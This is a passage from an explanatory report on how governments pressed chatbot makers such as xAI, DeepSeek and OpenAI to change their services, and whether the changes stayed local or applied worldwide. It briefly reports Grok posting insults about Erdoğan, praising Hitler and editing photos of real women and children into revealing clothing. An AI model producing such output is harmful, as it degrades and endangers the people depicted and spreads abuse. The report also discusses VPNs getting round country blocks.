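None of the demands from South Korea's privacy commission concerned what DeepSeek told Koreans. The commission did not act on the filters that blocked their questions about Tiananmen Square, because a privacy regulator has no mandate to do so.

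### Fifty posts in Turkey

Turkey objected to what Grok said. After xAI updated the chatbot on 6 July 2025, it posted vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. On 9 July, at the request of prosecutors, a criminal court in Ankara restricted the chatbot on public order grounds under Law No. 5651, the country's internet law.

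The Turkish court probably blocked only some of Grok's content, as Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports, although The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes a ban on Grok itself. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor in Istanbul, put the number at about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), and people in Turkey could still reach Grok's account when another order came later. The court could block individual answers because Grok replies to X users in public posts, each with its own address that a court can list and X can hide, whereas private chats create no comparable posts to block.

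The Ankara order applied only to answers that Grok had already given. xAI removed some of Grok's posts that week, but the outcry over the chatbot's praise of Hitler explains the removals better than the order does. There are no reports that Turkey got xAI to change the model or its instructions, or that the block on the posts has ended.

The later, broader order covered Grok's whole account on X and cited national security and public order, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. X had not complied when Bianet published its report. To enforce the order against the company's will, Turkey would probably have had to slow down or block X for everyone.

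### Grok's image editor in Indonesia and Malaysia

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or bikinis. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 ministerial regulation that forbids online services to carry prohibited content. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it a day later. It had already written to X and xAI twice, and complained that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Both governments wanted safeguards that would stop Grok from making such pictures at all.

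On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept to its commitments. Journalists reported that Grok's separate app still made some of these pictures after the announcement.

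Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to cut off access, and they almost certainly added to the urgency, but they might not have obtained a worldwide change on their own. X was under pressure from larger markets at the same time. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, the European Commission was collecting evidence, and California's attorney general began an inquiry on the day of the announcement.

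### One country or everywhere

Companies made some of these changes for one country and others for all their users.

| Change | Government that pressed for it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: form to keep chats out of training | Italy | Europe |
| DeepSeek: warning under the chat box | Italy | Wherever users write in Italian |
| DeepSeek: terms of use in Italian by default | Italy | Italian internet addresses |
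| DeepSeek: fewer hallucinations (promised) | Italy | Worldwide |
| DeepSeek: right to refuse data transfers | South Korea | South Korea |
| Grok: about 50 posts hidden | Turkey | Turkey |
| Grok: no editing of real people into revealing clothes | Indonesia, Malaysia and others | Worldwide, on Grok's X account |

Whether a change made for one country affects users elsewhere depends partly on where in the service the company makes it. All users share the same weights, so anything DeepSeek trains into its model for Italy also reaches users in Peru. Notices, filters and account rules are easy to limit to one country, because the service can apply different versions based on the user's internet address or language.

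A company may still apply a change in other countries when it could have limited it to one. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, required some of its tools for ChatGPT "at least" for people connecting from Italy. *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* (Privacy Laws & Business) reports that OpenAI gave the opt-out form to all European users, and VelvetMag (2023) reports that it extended some measures to people outside Europe. The GDPR applies across the Union, so a form for Italians alone would have left OpenAI open to the same complaint in France and Spain. In Grok's case, few customers outside Indonesia would have publicly defended the image feature.

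The effects of political demands are more likely to stay local, because an answer that satisfies one government may anger users or officials elsewhere. If xAI had taught Grok to praise Erdoğan worldwide, it would have caused a scandal in Germany. Hiding posts only in Turkey did the company very little harm.

### What a market is worth

A company will normally accept a demand if meeting it costs less than losing the country's users. Suppose a chatbot earns $3 million a year in one country and $300,000 in another, and both governments want a filter that would cost $1 million a year to build and run. On money alone, the company would build the filter to stay in the first country but not to stay in the second. Once the filter exists, however, switching it on in the second country costs almost nothing. A small state can therefore often get a filter that a larger one has already obtained, but would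 struggle to get one built for it alone.

The cases fit this reasoning fairly well. China's market is large enough that Apple waited two years, until its AI features met Chinese requirements. Italy is much smaller, but its orders rest on EU law, so OpenAI had reason to expect other EU regulators to follow. Turkey has more people than Italy, but other countries did not take up its complaint about insults to its president, and the posts were hidden only in Turkey.

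A government can have leverage over a company that earns no direct revenue in its country. DeepSeek earned nothing directly from its free Italian users, yet it hired lawyers, made three rounds of proposals to the competition authority and offered its staff workshops on Italian consumer law, presumably because it wanted to sell in Europe later. Other companies worry about their app store listings, advertisers or investors, which gives governments more ways to apply pressure.

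Whether a company complies depends at least as much on what a state demands as on the size of its market. DeepSeek could quickly translate a notice, but it could hardly have obeyed an order never to make a false statement. A company faced with an impossible demand will leave the market, however valuable, or promise to try and hope that nobody measures the result.

Regulators sometimes act against a model itself. According to IAPP, the Korean privacy commission required the deletion of a model built with customer data that had gone to China from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. A similar order against DeepSeek's main model would have affected all its users, and the company would very probably have left South Korea rather than comply.

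### Ways around a block

A virtual private network (VPN) relays a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so that the user appears to be there. It can get a person in Ankara past a website block, and it also gets around rules that depend on the user's IP address. A user in Italy who connects through Zurich might get DeepSeek's English terms. A VPN helps less with phone apps because, as TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* explains, it doesn't change the country of a user's app store account.

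Most people don't bother to get around a block, so even an imperfect one can hurt a company that wants millions of users. Those who do are often the people the government most wants to stop. A ban on Grok's image editor, for example, protects women from casual abusers more than from determined ones.

Open-weight models are harder for states to control, because blocking a service doesn't stop people from running the model themselves. People in Milan could still run R1 this way. That met the Garante's concern about data stored in China, but it wouldn't help a government that objected to the model's answers. Image generators with open weights can also produce the pictures that Indonesia objected to, without a company's filter to stop them. A state can still pursue people who run or misuse such models on its territory, but it has to find them one by one.

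Companies can also stay out of a country instead of meeting its demands. If OpenAI had decided that Italy wasn't worth the effort, the ban would have protected Italians' data by denying them the product, and the model would have kept answering everyone else as before.

### The same switch for a censor

Human rights groups object that the power to block a chatbot over pictures of undressed children also lets a government block one that talks about corruption. Turkey's use of Law No. 5651 supports this objection. Article 8/A, the basis for the later order against Grok, lets the telecommunications regulator block a site without first going to a court. Global Voices' *Digital censorship and political repression* (2025) cites figures from the monitoring project Free Web Turkey showing that Turkey blocked access to 219,059 web addresses in 2023, including 14,680 news items, most often about corruption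 and irregularities. In May 2025 the authorities blocked the X account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival.

Indonesia's 2020 regulation defines prohibited content to include material that disturbs public order. Few people would object to using this definition against child sexual abuse material, but a minister could also apply it to a chatbot's account of a protest in Papua.

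Defenders of such powers reply that every state needs some way to enforce its law against foreign companies, and that without blocking, the law would bind only firms that choose to open a local office. That is a strong argument for having the power, but it leaves open who should control it. Italy's Garante published its reasons and a list of conditions that OpenAI could meet, and a court later annulled the fine the Garante had imposed. When the order against Grok's whole account became public in Turkey, nobody outside the case knew which court had issued it.

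Even if one government follows good procedure, once a company has built a system that gives different answers in different countries, the next government needs only a law and a market the company wants to keep. A safeguard for children can also make political control easier, because a service that checks identity documents to verify ages knows who asked each question. The Garante's 2023 age gate relied on whatever age the user typed in, which protected children poorly but left adults anonymous.
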